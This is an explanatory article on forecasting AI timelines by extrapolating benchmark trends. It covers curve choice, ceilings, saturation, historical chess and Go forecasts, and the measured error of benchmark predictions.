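# Benchmark trend extrapolation as a method for forecasting AI timelines

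## What is benchmark trend extrapolation, and what does a forecast made with it assume?

Benchmark trend extrapolation is a method for forecasting when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach a milestone, such as being able to do all of a programmer's work. People in the field call such forecasts "AI timelines". A forecaster fits a curve to the scores that successive AI systems got on a test, then extends the curve until it reaches the score chosen to represent the milestone. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, lists trend extrapolation alongside three other quantitative methods, which are surveys of experts, prediction markets, and models that estimate when enough computing power will be available.

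### Benchmarks and saturation

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as exam questions, programming problems or small research projects, with a scoring rule. Usually a program does the scoring, either by comparing the answer with a key or by running the code and checking that it works. The score is the share of tasks the system gets right. Since every model faces the same tasks, results from different companies and years can go on one chart. A standard example is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice exam across many academic and professional subjects. GPT-3 scored about 44 percent on it in 2020. By 2024 several leading models scored over 86 percent, close to the roughly 90 percent that Sarma and colleagues give for human experts.

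After that, the exam could measure little further improvement. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so close to its ceiling that the differences between their scores could be due to chance. A score s (as a fraction) on n questions has a standard error of about √(s(1 − s)/n). Suppose a test has 400 questions, the best model scores 92 percent and the fifth best scores 88. The standard error of the difference is then about 2.1 percentage points. At the usual 95% level, a gap of up to 4.1 points could be due to chance, so this four-point gap isn't enough to conclude that the first model is more capable.

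Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, built an index on this comparison, adjusted so that very large tests do not dominate, and found 29 of 60 language benchmarks saturated. They call it stagnation when the top models' scores bunch together well below the ceiling, because a better kind of model may spread the scores out again. But their index uses the best score so far in place of the ceiling, so it cannot fully separate saturation from stagnation.

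Developers tend to drop a test once it reaches this point. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 were released without MMLU scores. It adds that developers may also leave out a score because of cost or positioning. Either way, the trend line on that benchmark ends, regardless of any later progress in AI.

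### From scores to a date

A forecast takes five steps: choose a measure, collect the frontier results by release date, fit a curve, choose the level that stands for the milestone, and read off the date. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) illustrates the early steps. It takes public data on the length of task that AI models complete 80 percent of the time, keeps the ten models with "gpt" in their names, takes logarithms, fits a straight line and extends it to the end of 2030. It gives a projected score but names no milestone. Each of the five steps rests on an assumption, and some of these assumptions are much safer than others.

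A forecast assumes that its measure tracks the ability being forecast, and that equal steps on the measure reflect equal gains in that ability. A percentage score cannot go above 100, so forecasters who look years ahead prefer a scale with no upper limit. The best known is the 50% time horizon of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it as the task length, measured in skilled-human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. Equal steps on such a scale need not be equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A trend measured just after AI has crossed an easy stretch will therefore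 overstate the pace of progress.

Extrapolation also requires a measure on which AI already shows some ability. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that extrapolation is often the better guide for tasks AI can do with at least minimal competence, but a poor one for tasks it cannot do at all. Erdil cites a table from a 2016 *Harvard Business Review* article on what AI could and could not do. The table omits question answering, image generation, programming and mathematics, so a forecaster extrapolating from the capabilities it lists would have had no trend to extend for any of them.

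The next step is to find the frontier, the best result any model had achieved by each date. Forecasters follow the frontier because a milestone is reached when the first system can do something. An average would include small models that companies build to be cheap or fast, and many releases of those would lower it even while the best systems kept improving. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) therefore extrapolates only from models that were state of the art at release. The GPT-only selection above does not meet this standard because it leaves out every Claude and Gemini model and keeps gpt-oss-120b, a free-to-download model that came out at about the same time as GPT-5 and is weaker.

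Even a carefully drawn frontier assumes that testers tested the best models and got their best performance. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns readers not to treat its list as complete, and in May 2026 it had no figure for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. Models that a company has built but not released are also missing, which matters if the milestone will be reached first inside a company.

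The forecaster then fits a curve to the past results, which assumes that whatever drove them will keep driving results in the same way. As Sarma and colleagues point out, the method cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau. Most of the literature uses one of three shapes. Straight-line growth adds the same amount in each period. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor in each period, so it has a constant doubling time. Logistic growth starts out like an exponential, then slows as it nears a ceiling, which gives an S-shape. In the invented figures below, all three start at 2 hours and reach 4 hours after six months, and the logistic curve has a ceiling of 40 hours.

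| Time elapsed | Straight line | Exponential | Logistic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 2 hours | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| 6 months | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 year | 6 | 8 | 7.6 |
| 2 years | 10 | 32 | 20.4 |
| 3 years | 14 | 128 | 32.9 |

The exponential and the logistic differ by less than the error in most measurements after one year, but by a factor of almost four after three years. This is one reason METR doesn't fit a logistic curve to time horizons. When the data cover only the left side of the S, tiny differences in the data produce very different estimates of the ceiling. The other reason is that METR had seen no sign of a slowdown, and an exponential fit its data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line did. A percentage score, by contrast, has a ceiling that is known in advance, so a curve that levels off is the natural choice.

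Exponential growth is hard to read on an ordinary chart because the curve looks almost flat for years and then rises steeply. Forecasters therefore use a logarithmic axis, on which equal distances represent equal multiples, so a doubling from 2 to 4 covers the same height as a doubling from 64 to 128. If every doubling also takes the same time, the points lie on a straight line, and forecasters can fit the exponential by fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the data.

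### Choosing the level

So far, the forecast is only of a benchmark score. To turn it into a forecast of a milestone, someone has to assume that a certain score corresponds to a certain event in the world, and the scores alone can't establish which one does. *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, calls this the great trouble with the method. Extending a steady line by a year or two often works reasonably well, but people usually want to know what will happen when the line reaches a given score.

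AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, part of a well-known scenario about the near future of AI, defines its milestone unusually explicitly. The milestone is a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task the best engineer at the leading AI company does, much faster and more cheaply. One of the forecast's two methods dates this event by extending the time-horizon trend. This requires a judgment about how long a task an AI must be able to complete to count as a superhuman coder, which fitting a curve to the trend cannot provide. A reader can accept the projected horizon for 2028 and reject the claim that an AI with that horizon would be a superhuman coder, or the reverse. New test results can show that a projected score was wrong, but the milestone forecast could still be wrong even if every score matched the projection.

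### Reading off the date

For an exponential trend the last step is one line of algebra. If the measure doubles at a constant pace, its value at time t is H₀ × 2^((t − t₀)/d). Setting that equal to the level for the milestone and solving for the time gives

T = t₀ + d × log₂(M / H₀)

where

- T is the forecast date;
- t₀ is the starting date;
- H₀ is the value of the trend at the starting date;
- d is the doubling time;
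- M is the level that stands for the milestone;
- log₂(M / H₀) is the number of doublings needed to get from H₀ to M.

In an invented case, the trend stands at 2 hours today and doubles every 6 months, and the milestone is 128 hours. The milestone is 64 times today's value, so reaching it takes six doublings, or three years. A straight line with the same growth over the first six months would add 2 hours every six months and take 31.5 years to get there, so the forecast depends mostly on the choice of curve.

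Under this formula, a small error in the doubling time can move the date more than a large error in the required level. If the right level was 256 hours rather than 128, the date moves by one doubling, or six months. If the doubling time is 8 months rather than 6, all six doublings take longer and the date moves by a year. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer by foxphilip, gives another example of how a large difference in task length becomes a small difference in dates. On the trend of early 2026, AI would complete week-long tasks in 2028 and year-long tasks in 2031. A working year is about fifty times as long as a working week, but that is fewer than six doublings, which take a little over three years at the long-run pace of seven months each. People who disagree widely about how hard the milestone is can therefore forecast similar dates if they agree on the doubling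 time and believe it will hold.

A forecaster also has to specify which event the date refers to. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when it spreads into widely used products and when it measurably affects productivity or jobs. Extrapolating a benchmark trend forecasts only the first of these dates. So a researcher who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right.

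### Why people use it, and two standing difficulties

The method's main attraction is that other people can check the work. METR publishes its raw data and analysis code, so anyone can redo the fit with a different curve or a different set of models. The assumptions are explicit, so a critic can say which one is wrong instead of arguing with somebody's intuition. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which presents an elaborate model of this kind, offers as a best guess that quantitative extrapolation has a better historical record than intuition alone.

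These forecasts also have the virtue that they can be proved wrong. In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted the longest 50% time horizon that METR would have measured by the end of the year. The best model's horizon was then about five hours, and the long-run trend of slightly under two doublings a year implied somewhat less than 20 hours by year-end. Cotra raised the median forecast to 24 hours in case progress had sped up, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. By early March, with ten months left in the year, a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) judged the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

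The estimate that prompted this verdict had a 95% confidence interval (the range of values the data leave plausible) of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had almost run out of tasks hard enough to narrow this range. This is the first of the method's two central difficulties. Any one benchmark covers a limited range of difficulty, which the best models soon exceed, so the newest points on the chart, where the extrapolation starts, become the least reliable. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one statistical mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent and changed older models' horizons less. METR has since added much longer tasks, as Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But the full title of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving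 rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), also describes those capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

The other difficulty is that a model can do well on tests, even long ones, without being able to do a job. In November 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, even though the six included the two models at the top of its index of benchmark results (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

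## How was AI progress extrapolated before large language models?

Before about 2020, no single test covered AI as a whole, so forecasters extrapolated trends in particular tasks. Chess had the longest record and the clearest milestone, the defeat of the human world champion.

### Chess

Chess players, human or machine, earn a rating on the Elo scale from their results against one another. The gap between two ratings gives the stronger player's expected score per game, with a draw counting as half a win:

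E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where

- E is the expected score, between 0 and 1;
- D is the stronger player's lead in rating points.

An Elo lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64 percent, a lead of 200 gives 76 percent and a lead of 400 gives 91 percent. The scale has no ceiling, and a 200-point lead gives the same expected score among beginners as among grandmasters. Because people and machines could play each other, they could be rated on the same scale, and the champion's rating marked the level a machine had to reach. Few later AI milestones could be placed on the same scale as the machines.

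The earliest famous forecast was not based on a trend. In 1957 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, predicted that a computer would be chess champion within ten years, as Norvig recalls in *The Machine Age* (2011). In 1984 a panel of experts could not agree whether a computer would ever beat the best human player, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*. Still, computers' chess ratings were climbing steadily, from 800 points in 1956 to over 2,700 in 1997 on a chart in Moravec's *ROBOT* (1998), an average of about 46 points a year.

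In *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), the inventor Ray Kurzweil extrapolated the trend in computer chess ratings. According to *KURZWEIL SAYS IT'S JUST A MATTER OF TIME*, a retrospective blog post from 2002, computers were gaining about 45 points a year while the best human rating barely moved, so he predicted that computers would overtake the best human player in 1998. In the passage of the book quoted in the profile *Ray Kurzweil*, he predicted only that this would happen "before the end of the century". IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997. The chess master David Levy recounts in HuffPost's *The Games Computers Play* that he had also published a forecast, for exactly 1997.

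Kurzweil's date was sensitive to the starting point. Deep Thought, the strongest machine of 1990, had an official rating of 2,552 that summer. A rating rising from there by 45 points a year would reach 2,800, roughly Kasparov's level, around the start of 1996.

In *A Grandmaster Chess Machine*, Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues (1990), who built Deep Thought, extrapolated chess strength from computing speed rather than from dates. In the 1970s, searching one ply deeper (one more move by one side) had added about 200 rating points. Each extra ply meant examining about six times as many positions. Their next machine would examine a billion positions a second instead of 750,000, or about 1,300 times as many, which was enough for four more plies (6⁴ = 1,296) and so for 800 points. Added to Deep Thought's playing level of about 2,600, this gave 3,400, and the team thought the machine might beat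 Kasparov "perhaps as soon as 1992".

The win took five years longer than predicted. Deep Blue examined only 200 million positions a second, according to an essay by Kurzweil excerpted in *Ray Kurzweil is incompetent for computer chess* (Tueschen, 2003). Under the team's rule of 200 rating points per ply, even that speed should have added about 620 points, enough to score five and a half out of six against a player rated just under 2,800, but Deep Blue scored three and a half. Six games are a small sample, but older evidence also suggested that the rule overestimated gains at high ratings. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) describes experiments from the 1970s in which the chess machine Belle played against versions of itself that searched to different depths. The gain was 200 points per ply between ratings of 1,400 and 2,000 but shrank at higher ratings, and Hsu and colleagues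 had applied the rule well above that range.

The date also depends on what counts as passing the human level. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* notes that winning one match did not show that Deep Blue had the higher rating. Deep Blue also had 256 specialised chess processors, whereas the Swedish Chess Computer Association tests programs on standard hardware. On the Swedish list, the top program did not pass the top human rating until 2006, when Rybka 1.2 stood at 2,902 and Kasparov at 2,851. Kurzweil's forecast of 1998 was a year later than Deep Blue's win but eight years earlier than this rating crossover. Ratings earned against other programs are only roughly comparable with human ratings.

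### Go

Go players measure differences in strength in stones, the extra pieces a weaker player needs at the start to make the game even. One amateur rank is worth about one stone. Grace found that programs had gained around a stone a year for three decades, but unevenly. In a yearly challenge against strong young players, the handicap the best program needed fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year, but at another point it did not fall for three years. The program Zen19 rose from 1-dan (the lowest expert rank) in 2009 to 5-dan in 2012, according to *Computers are very good at the game of Go*.

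The Go program Zen19, a 5-dan amateur, would have gained another four stones by 2016 if it had kept improving by one stone a year. Whether that was enough to make it world champion depended on the gap between a 5-dan amateur and the best professional, with each extra stone taking another year. In 2011 the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend and expected programs to pass the best humans in about four years. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, in March 2016. Yamashita's forecast was off by about a year. But the top programs had risen through the ranks more slowly after 2011, so a forecaster who extended the trend again in early 2015 would probably have predicted a later date.

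People who reasoned from the difficulty of Go did worse. *Notch one more for computers* quotes a 1997 *New York Times* article suggesting that computers might take a hundred years or more to beat humans at Go. Levy, who had been right about chess, expected a computer champion around 2035. One reason was that Go has 361 possible opening moves, compared with 20 in chess. Another was that strong players could not explain why a position was good, so programmers could not write their knowledge down. AlphaGo avoided the second obstacle by learning from millions of positions in recorded games. Bettors in an online prediction game came closer. In August 1997 they put the chance of a computer Go champion before 2020 at about 60 percent, according to *Re: Computers and games* (Finney, 1997).

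It is harder to tell whether AlphaGo broke the trend, because the programs in the trend ran on very different hardware. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* notes that programs at a November 2014 event ran on laptops with two processor cores. Eleven months later, AlphaGo used 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips. In DeepMind's own tests, more hardware alone raised AlphaGo's Elo rating from around 2,200 to well over 3,000, roughly the gap between amateur and professional. DeepMind also put 15 to 20 people on the project, whereas individuals, pairs and university groups had written most earlier programs.

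But the new method mattered too. Without looking ahead, AlphaGo's neural networks played about as well as the best earlier programs, which simulated thousands of games. Measuring how much the method contributed would require running those earlier programs on comparable hardware. A trend line through the older results, which came from small teams using modest machines, could not forecast when a large company would decide to work on Go.

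### Separating hardware from algorithms

Hardware and software may not keep improving together, so it helps forecasters to know how much each contributed to past progress. Grace's survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimated software's contribution in each area by subtracting an estimate of hardware's contribution from total progress. For chess, the evidence included a comparison of old and new software on equivalent machines, in which Rybka 1.1, the best program of 2006, rated about 200 points below the later Rybka 4.1. It also included the Swedish list's move to faster machines in 2008, which raised the average program's rating by 120 points.

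The six domains were logic problems, games, factoring, physics simulation, operations research and machine learning.

| Area | Pace of improvement | Part due to hardware |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Boolean satisfiability (finding values that make a logical formula true) | 5–15% a year | Not estimated |
| Chess | About 50 Elo points a year | About half |
| Go | About one stone a year | About half |
| Factoring large numbers | About 5.5 more digits a year | Unclear; computing effort grew ten-thousandfold |
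| Physics simulation | Exponential growth in effective speed | About half |
| Mixed integer programming (a form of optimisation) | Speed roughly doubled each year | None; the tests used the same modern hardware |
| Machine learning | Steeply diminishing gains in percentage accuracy | Not estimated |

Overall, algorithms contributed between 50 and 100 percent as much as hardware. If chips had stopped improving, a forecaster might have expected chess programs to improve about half as fast, although the estimates are noisy. Grace also warns that some examples were chosen because they had improved quickly. The simulation figures, for instance, come from a report that argued for more simulation research.

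The survey's point about scales applies to any extrapolation, since the same history can look exponential on one scale and straight on another. Doubling a chess program's speed doubles the number of positions it examines, but adds a fixed amount to its search depth and a roughly fixed number of Elo points to its rating. In machine translation, progress measured in percentage points seemed to be slowing, but a one-point gain may make the software much more useful at 90 percent accuracy than at 30 percent.

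### Image recognition

The older trends were most misleading in machine learning. Grace quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who in 2012 expected software for vision and language to level off well below human ability on most tasks. The speech researcher Roger Moore thought error rates for transcribing conversation were settling between 20 and 50 percent. In October 2012, a team led by Geoffrey Hinton entered a neural network in the ImageNet contest, in which programs label photographs. An answer counted as correct if the right label was among the program's five guesses. According to an email from the researcher Yann LeCun that Grace reprints, Hinton's team got about 15 percent wrong, while everyone else got about 25 percent wrong.

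*Review of state-of-the-arts in artificial intelligence* (2016) reports that the best error rate by 2016 was 3.08 percent, compared with 5.1 percent for humans. The rate had fallen from 15 percent, halving about every year and a half, and it kept falling after it passed the human figure. Some of the official labels were wrong, so part of the remaining error came from the test itself. The annual contest ended in 2017. Image classification is also only a small part of vision, and *Measuring the Progress of AI Research* describes it as the simplest subproblem in the field.

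In June 2017 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, launched *Measuring the Progress of AI Research*, saying there was no good single place to find the best results on well-defined AI tests. The project's public notebook collected results by problem, such as game playing, reading comprehension and writing code. EFF also supplied data for the first AI Index, a yearly report on the field. *Measuring the Progress of AI Research* gave forecasters data for trend lines but did not choose milestones or dates, and it was not updated after 2017. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, published specific forecasts in early 2017 and later scored them. He kept to short horizons so that he would get feedback quickly. Forecasts of language model scores followed from 2021.

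### How often do trends jump?

The ImageNet result of 2012 raises the question of how often progress suddenly jumps ahead of a steady trend. AI Impacts, a research group that Grace helped to found, searched the history of technology for such jumps and measured each by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier pace. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports on 37 technological trends. Ten events clearly brought more than a century of progress at once, and another five brought between ten and a hundred years. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, equaled 2,085 years of earlier progress in the speed of sending a short message across the ocean, according to *AI Impacts: Historic trends in technological progress*.

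AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate in the Swedish Chess Computer Association's ratings between 1984 and 2018. The largest jump it noted, in 2008, was equal to four years of progress. Part of that jump came from a change of test machines, which coincided with the release of a stronger version of the chess program Rybka.

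Ten of the 37 trends had large jumps, so a forecaster cannot rule one out. But many of the trends ran for decades or centuries, so the chance of a jump in any particular five years is much lower than ten in 37. The telegraph was also a different technology from the ships it replaced, while the chess programs on the Swedish list improved mostly through faster search and better software, which may help explain why their ratings rose so evenly.

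### Human level without general ability

In 1990 Hsu and colleagues wrote that many people expected a successful chess machine to prove either that thinking can be modelled or that chess does not involve thinking. Deep Blue arrived roughly when one would have predicted from the trend in chess ratings, but it could only play chess. AlphaGo's learning methods had wider uses than Deep Blue's specialised design, but AlphaGo itself played only Go.

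Stanford News (2017) reported that the first AI Index counted chess, Go and the quiz show *Jeopardy!* among the areas where AI had reached human level. Yoav Shoham, who helped produce the Index, added that computers still lacked the common sense or general intelligence "of even a 5-year-old". Grace had warned in 2013 that progress on well-defined measures tends to overstate the progress people care about, since a speech recogniser's accuracy in one setting is easier to measure than the range of settings in which it works. Although a chess rating of 2,800 had a clear meaning, no rating corresponded to general intelligence, so the chess trend could not be used to predict when AI would reach it.

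## How well can a curve fitted to one benchmark predict its later scores?

Percentage scores can't exceed 100, unlike the chess ratings that Kurzweil extrapolated, so a rising straight line fitted to them eventually predicts impossible scores. On the multiple-choice exam MMLU, GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent in 2023, as Lee (2026) recounts in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*. A straight line through those two scores passes 100 percent in 2024, but GPT-4o, OpenAI's model of that year, scored 88.7 percent.

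### The logistic curve and its ceiling

Forecasters usually deal with this by fitting a logistic curve:

s = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

where

- s is the score at time t;
- L is the ceiling;
- k sets how steeply the curve rises;
- t₀ is the date when the score is half the ceiling, which is also when it rises fastest.

On multiple-choice tests the curve also needs a floor, because random guessing earns about 25 percent when each question has four options.

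The curve is easier to fit after converting each score s to its logit, ln(s / (L − s)), where L is the ceiling. If scores follow a logistic curve, their logits lie on a straight line with slope k. A forecaster can extend that line and convert the predicted logits back into scores. With a ceiling of 100 percent, a rise from 89 to 99 percent is about six times as large in logits as a rise from 50 to 60 percent.

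Suppose the best models score 10, 20 and 35 percent in three successive years, and we want to predict when they will reach 90. The average gain is 12.5 points a year, so a straight line from the latest score reaches 90 in about 4.4 years. For a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100, the three logits are −2.20, −1.39 and −0.62, an average rise of 0.79 a year. A score of 90 has a logit of 2.20, so this curve reaches it in about 3.6 years, while a logistic curve with a ceiling of 60 never reaches it.

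| Years after the latest score | Straight line | Logistic, ceiling 100 | Logistic, ceiling 60 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 47.5% | 54% | 47% |
| 2 | 60% | 72% | 54% |
| 3 | 72.5% | 85% | 58% |
| 4 | 85% | 93% | 59% |

The three scores don't show which ceiling is right. A curve with a ceiling of 100 can pass within 0.3 points of all of them, and a curve with a ceiling of 60 can pass within about half a point. Both gaps are smaller than the standard error of a 20 percent score on a 400-question test, which is 2 points. Another year of data would help distinguish the two logistic curves, but a score of 47 percent would fit both the straight line and the curve with a ceiling of 60.

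The curve's ceiling should be below 100 percent if the test contains mistakes, because a model that answers a mislabelled question correctly loses the point. About 6.5 percent of MMLU questions contain errors, so according to Lee a model cannot score much above 93 percent without cheating. In the invented example, lowering the ceiling from 100 to 93.5 percent moves the predicted date for reaching 90 percent from 3.6 years away to 4.7.

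The real MMLU scores show a similar effect. A logistic curve fitted through the GPT-3 and GPT-4 results with a ceiling of 100 predicts 92.7 percent for 2024 and 96.2 for 2025. With a ceiling of 93.5, it predicts 90.4 and 92.2. The actual scores Lee reports are 88.7 (GPT-4o) and 90.2 (GPT-4.1), so the lower ceiling cuts the error by more than half. A forecaster in 2023 would have had to know the share of faulty questions to choose that ceiling.

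Estimating a benchmark's ceiling from its scores works only once the scores have nearly levelled off. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, fitted a logistic curve, a straight line and a Gompertz curve (a lopsided S) to the frontier scores on five benchmarks up to the end of 2025. The fitted ceiling for MMLU was 94 percent, close to the real limit, but by then the scores had been nearly flat for two years. For HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the best fit was a Gompertz curve with a ceiling of 104 percent, which is impossible. A straight line fitted best on two mathematics benchmarks. Each fit used only seven to ten frontier results, and on MMLU all three shapes fitted about equally well.

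### Time, training compute or general ability

So far the horizontal axis has been calendar time. Release dates are public even for the most secretive companies, and a curve plotted against time gives a forecast date directly. Its weakness is that the date is only a proxy for the bigger training runs and better methods that improve models.

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is closer to a cause of higher scores. Researchers typically fit a straight line relating the logit of the score to the logarithm of compute. A forecaster can then estimate separately how much compute companies will be able to afford. But leading companies have mostly stopped publishing how much they use. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) examined 62 selected systems and found no compute estimate for 19 of the 27 closed ones, including every closed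 release from 2026.

Models trained with the same amount of compute also score higher over time. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated the score that the best models of a given size could reach. For models with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), it rose from 3 to 94 percent on hard mathematics problems between the earliest and latest models in their data, but only from 15 to 52 percent on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Some of this may reflect longer training, which uses more compute, but on the mathematics test the score attainable with a given amount of compute rose as well.

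A third choice of axis is general ability, which researchers estimate from a model's scores on other tests. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) collected scores on eight standard benchmarks for 77 models and found that a single weighted average accounted for nearly 80 percent of the variation. This axis accounts for differences in training efficiency, which can make two models with the same compute differ a lot in ability. But the method needs the new model's scores on other tests, so by itself it cannot predict the score of a model that nobody has built yet. To get a date, a forecaster must extrapolate ability over time and then convert ability into a score.

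General ability may also predict individual benchmark scores less well than it used to. In Krakauer's data, one component explained 92 percent of the variation across four benchmarks among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64 percent among models released from September 2024 onward. The later group had only four models with complete scores, so the drop could be due to chance. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) used 34 models to predict scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from scores on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software bugs. The 95 percent prediction interval was about 16 points either way.

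### How large the errors have been

In *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), David Owen related training compute to scores on BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied tasks. Developers often train small models for longer than is efficient, because small models are cheaper to run. Owen therefore counted each model's compute as the smallest amount that could have produced the same training loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) report in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* that this method could predict aggregate performance, but not performance on individual tasks.

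Ruan and colleagues tested whether the scores of weak models can predict those of strong ones. They fitted their curves on 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama-2-7B, a small model from Meta, and tested them on 30 models above that cutoff. Predictions based on general ability had much smaller errors than those based on compute. They also predicted GPT-4's results on two collections of agent tasks, which require many actions in a row, using only models that scored more than ten points lower. They published their formulas in May 2024, and by September the predictions had held up on 20 newer models, including the much larger Llama 3.1-405B. However, the team already had the new models' scores on the standard tests, so this tested whether ability carries over from one benchmark to another, and it covered only four months.

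Pimpale and colleagues came closer to the problem a timelines forecaster faces. Using 38 models and six benchmarks, they fitted curves to the older models, predicted the frontier scores of the next group, and then repeated this with more of the data. They compared six methods. Two predicted the score directly from compute or release date with a logistic curve. The other four first predicted a measure of ability with a straight line, then used that measure to predict the score. The measure was either a component computed from other benchmarks or a chess-style Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between two models' answers.

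| Route to the score | Typical error starting from compute | Typical error starting from release date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
| Through the Arena rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through the benchmark component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The errors are root-mean-square errors, which count large misses more heavily. Release date predicted scores better than compute did, as long as the forecast used a measure of ability as an intermediate step. Some of the test periods were only two months long, so the table provides little evidence about forecasts several years ahead.

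An error of 8 points shifts a forecast date more where the curve is flatter. The hypothetical logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 rises by about 20 points a year at its steepest, so an 8-point error there shifts the date by about five months. At a score of 90 percent, the curve rises by only 7 points a year, and the same error shifts the date by more than a year.

The team then forecast three agent benchmarks from release dates and Arena ratings. For January 2026, they expected a score of 54 percent on SWE-bench Verified with a simple setup and 87 percent with the best setup. The setup is the program that gives the model tools, prompts and extra attempts. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity problems, the corresponding forecasts were 55 and 66 percent. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, the forecast was 0.73, where 1 is the level of human experts.

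The setup mattered more than any error in the table. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33 percent of SWE-bench Verified in the team's simple setup and 62.2 percent in the best public one, so a forecast that doesn't specify the setup can be off by about 30 points even if the trend in the models is exactly right. The ceiling was a problem again, because RE-Bench scores can exceed 1. The team chose 1.67, an estimate of the best achievable performance. Their central date for reaching expert level was December 2026, with a 95 percent interval from August 2025 to May 2033.

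Newer tests have used far more models. Zhang and colleagues fitted a logistic curve of score against compute, meant to lie above 98 percent of models, then checked it on models from the following three months. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the target. This is less precise than it sounds, because the two points measure a share of models, not a score, and a two-point shortfall would mean that 4 percent of models beat the curve instead of the intended 2 percent. The curves also held for most benchmarks when the team added about 2,400 other open models, some released as late as March 2026. The main exception was again mathematics, where new models kept beating the curve. The rolling tests covered only amounts of compute that older models had already used, so they show that the curves were stable over time but not whether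 they would hold at larger scales.

The logistic shape may cause part of the error. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a neural network to predict accuracy on 66 tasks from a model's earlier accuracy and its losses on text held back from training. The network's average error was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for logistic curves. Both errors are smaller than those Pimpale and colleagues reported, but the network learned from checkpoints of open models, and forecasting the next frontier model's score from a release date is harder.

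### Why averages are easier to predict than single tasks

A benchmark's average score can be easier to forecast than its scores on individual tasks, partly because independent errors tend to cancel. If forecasts for 25 tasks each miss by about 15 points, some too high and some too low, and the misses are independent, the forecast of the average misses by only about 15/√25, or 3 points. Errors that all the tasks share do not cancel, so if a new training method lifts every score at once, the forecast of the average will be as wrong as the forecasts for the individual tasks.

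Single tasks also behave less regularly than the average suggests. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found a smooth, predictable relation between training loss and performance for 18 of them, or 39 percent. On the others, performance was noisy, showed no trend, fell as models improved, changed direction or jumped. Small changes in the test could matter. On one set of common-sense questions, performance rose cleanly in one research group's experiments but changed direction in another's, where the questions had fewer answer choices. The study used small research models and counted a logistic rise as a jump, so 39 percent is a low estimate of the share of tasks a flexible curve could fit.

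Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced some of the irregularity to multiple-choice scoring. A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text, and the probability of the correct answer rises quite steadily with compute. But the model gets the point only if that answer is more probable than every wrong option, and the probabilities of the wrong options also change. On one science exam, about 90 percent of questions showed a strong correlation between compute and the raw probability of the right answer. The figure dropped to 40 percent when the team compared the right answer only with the other options, and scoring each question as right or wrong weakened the relation further. Much of this noise averages out over a whole exam.

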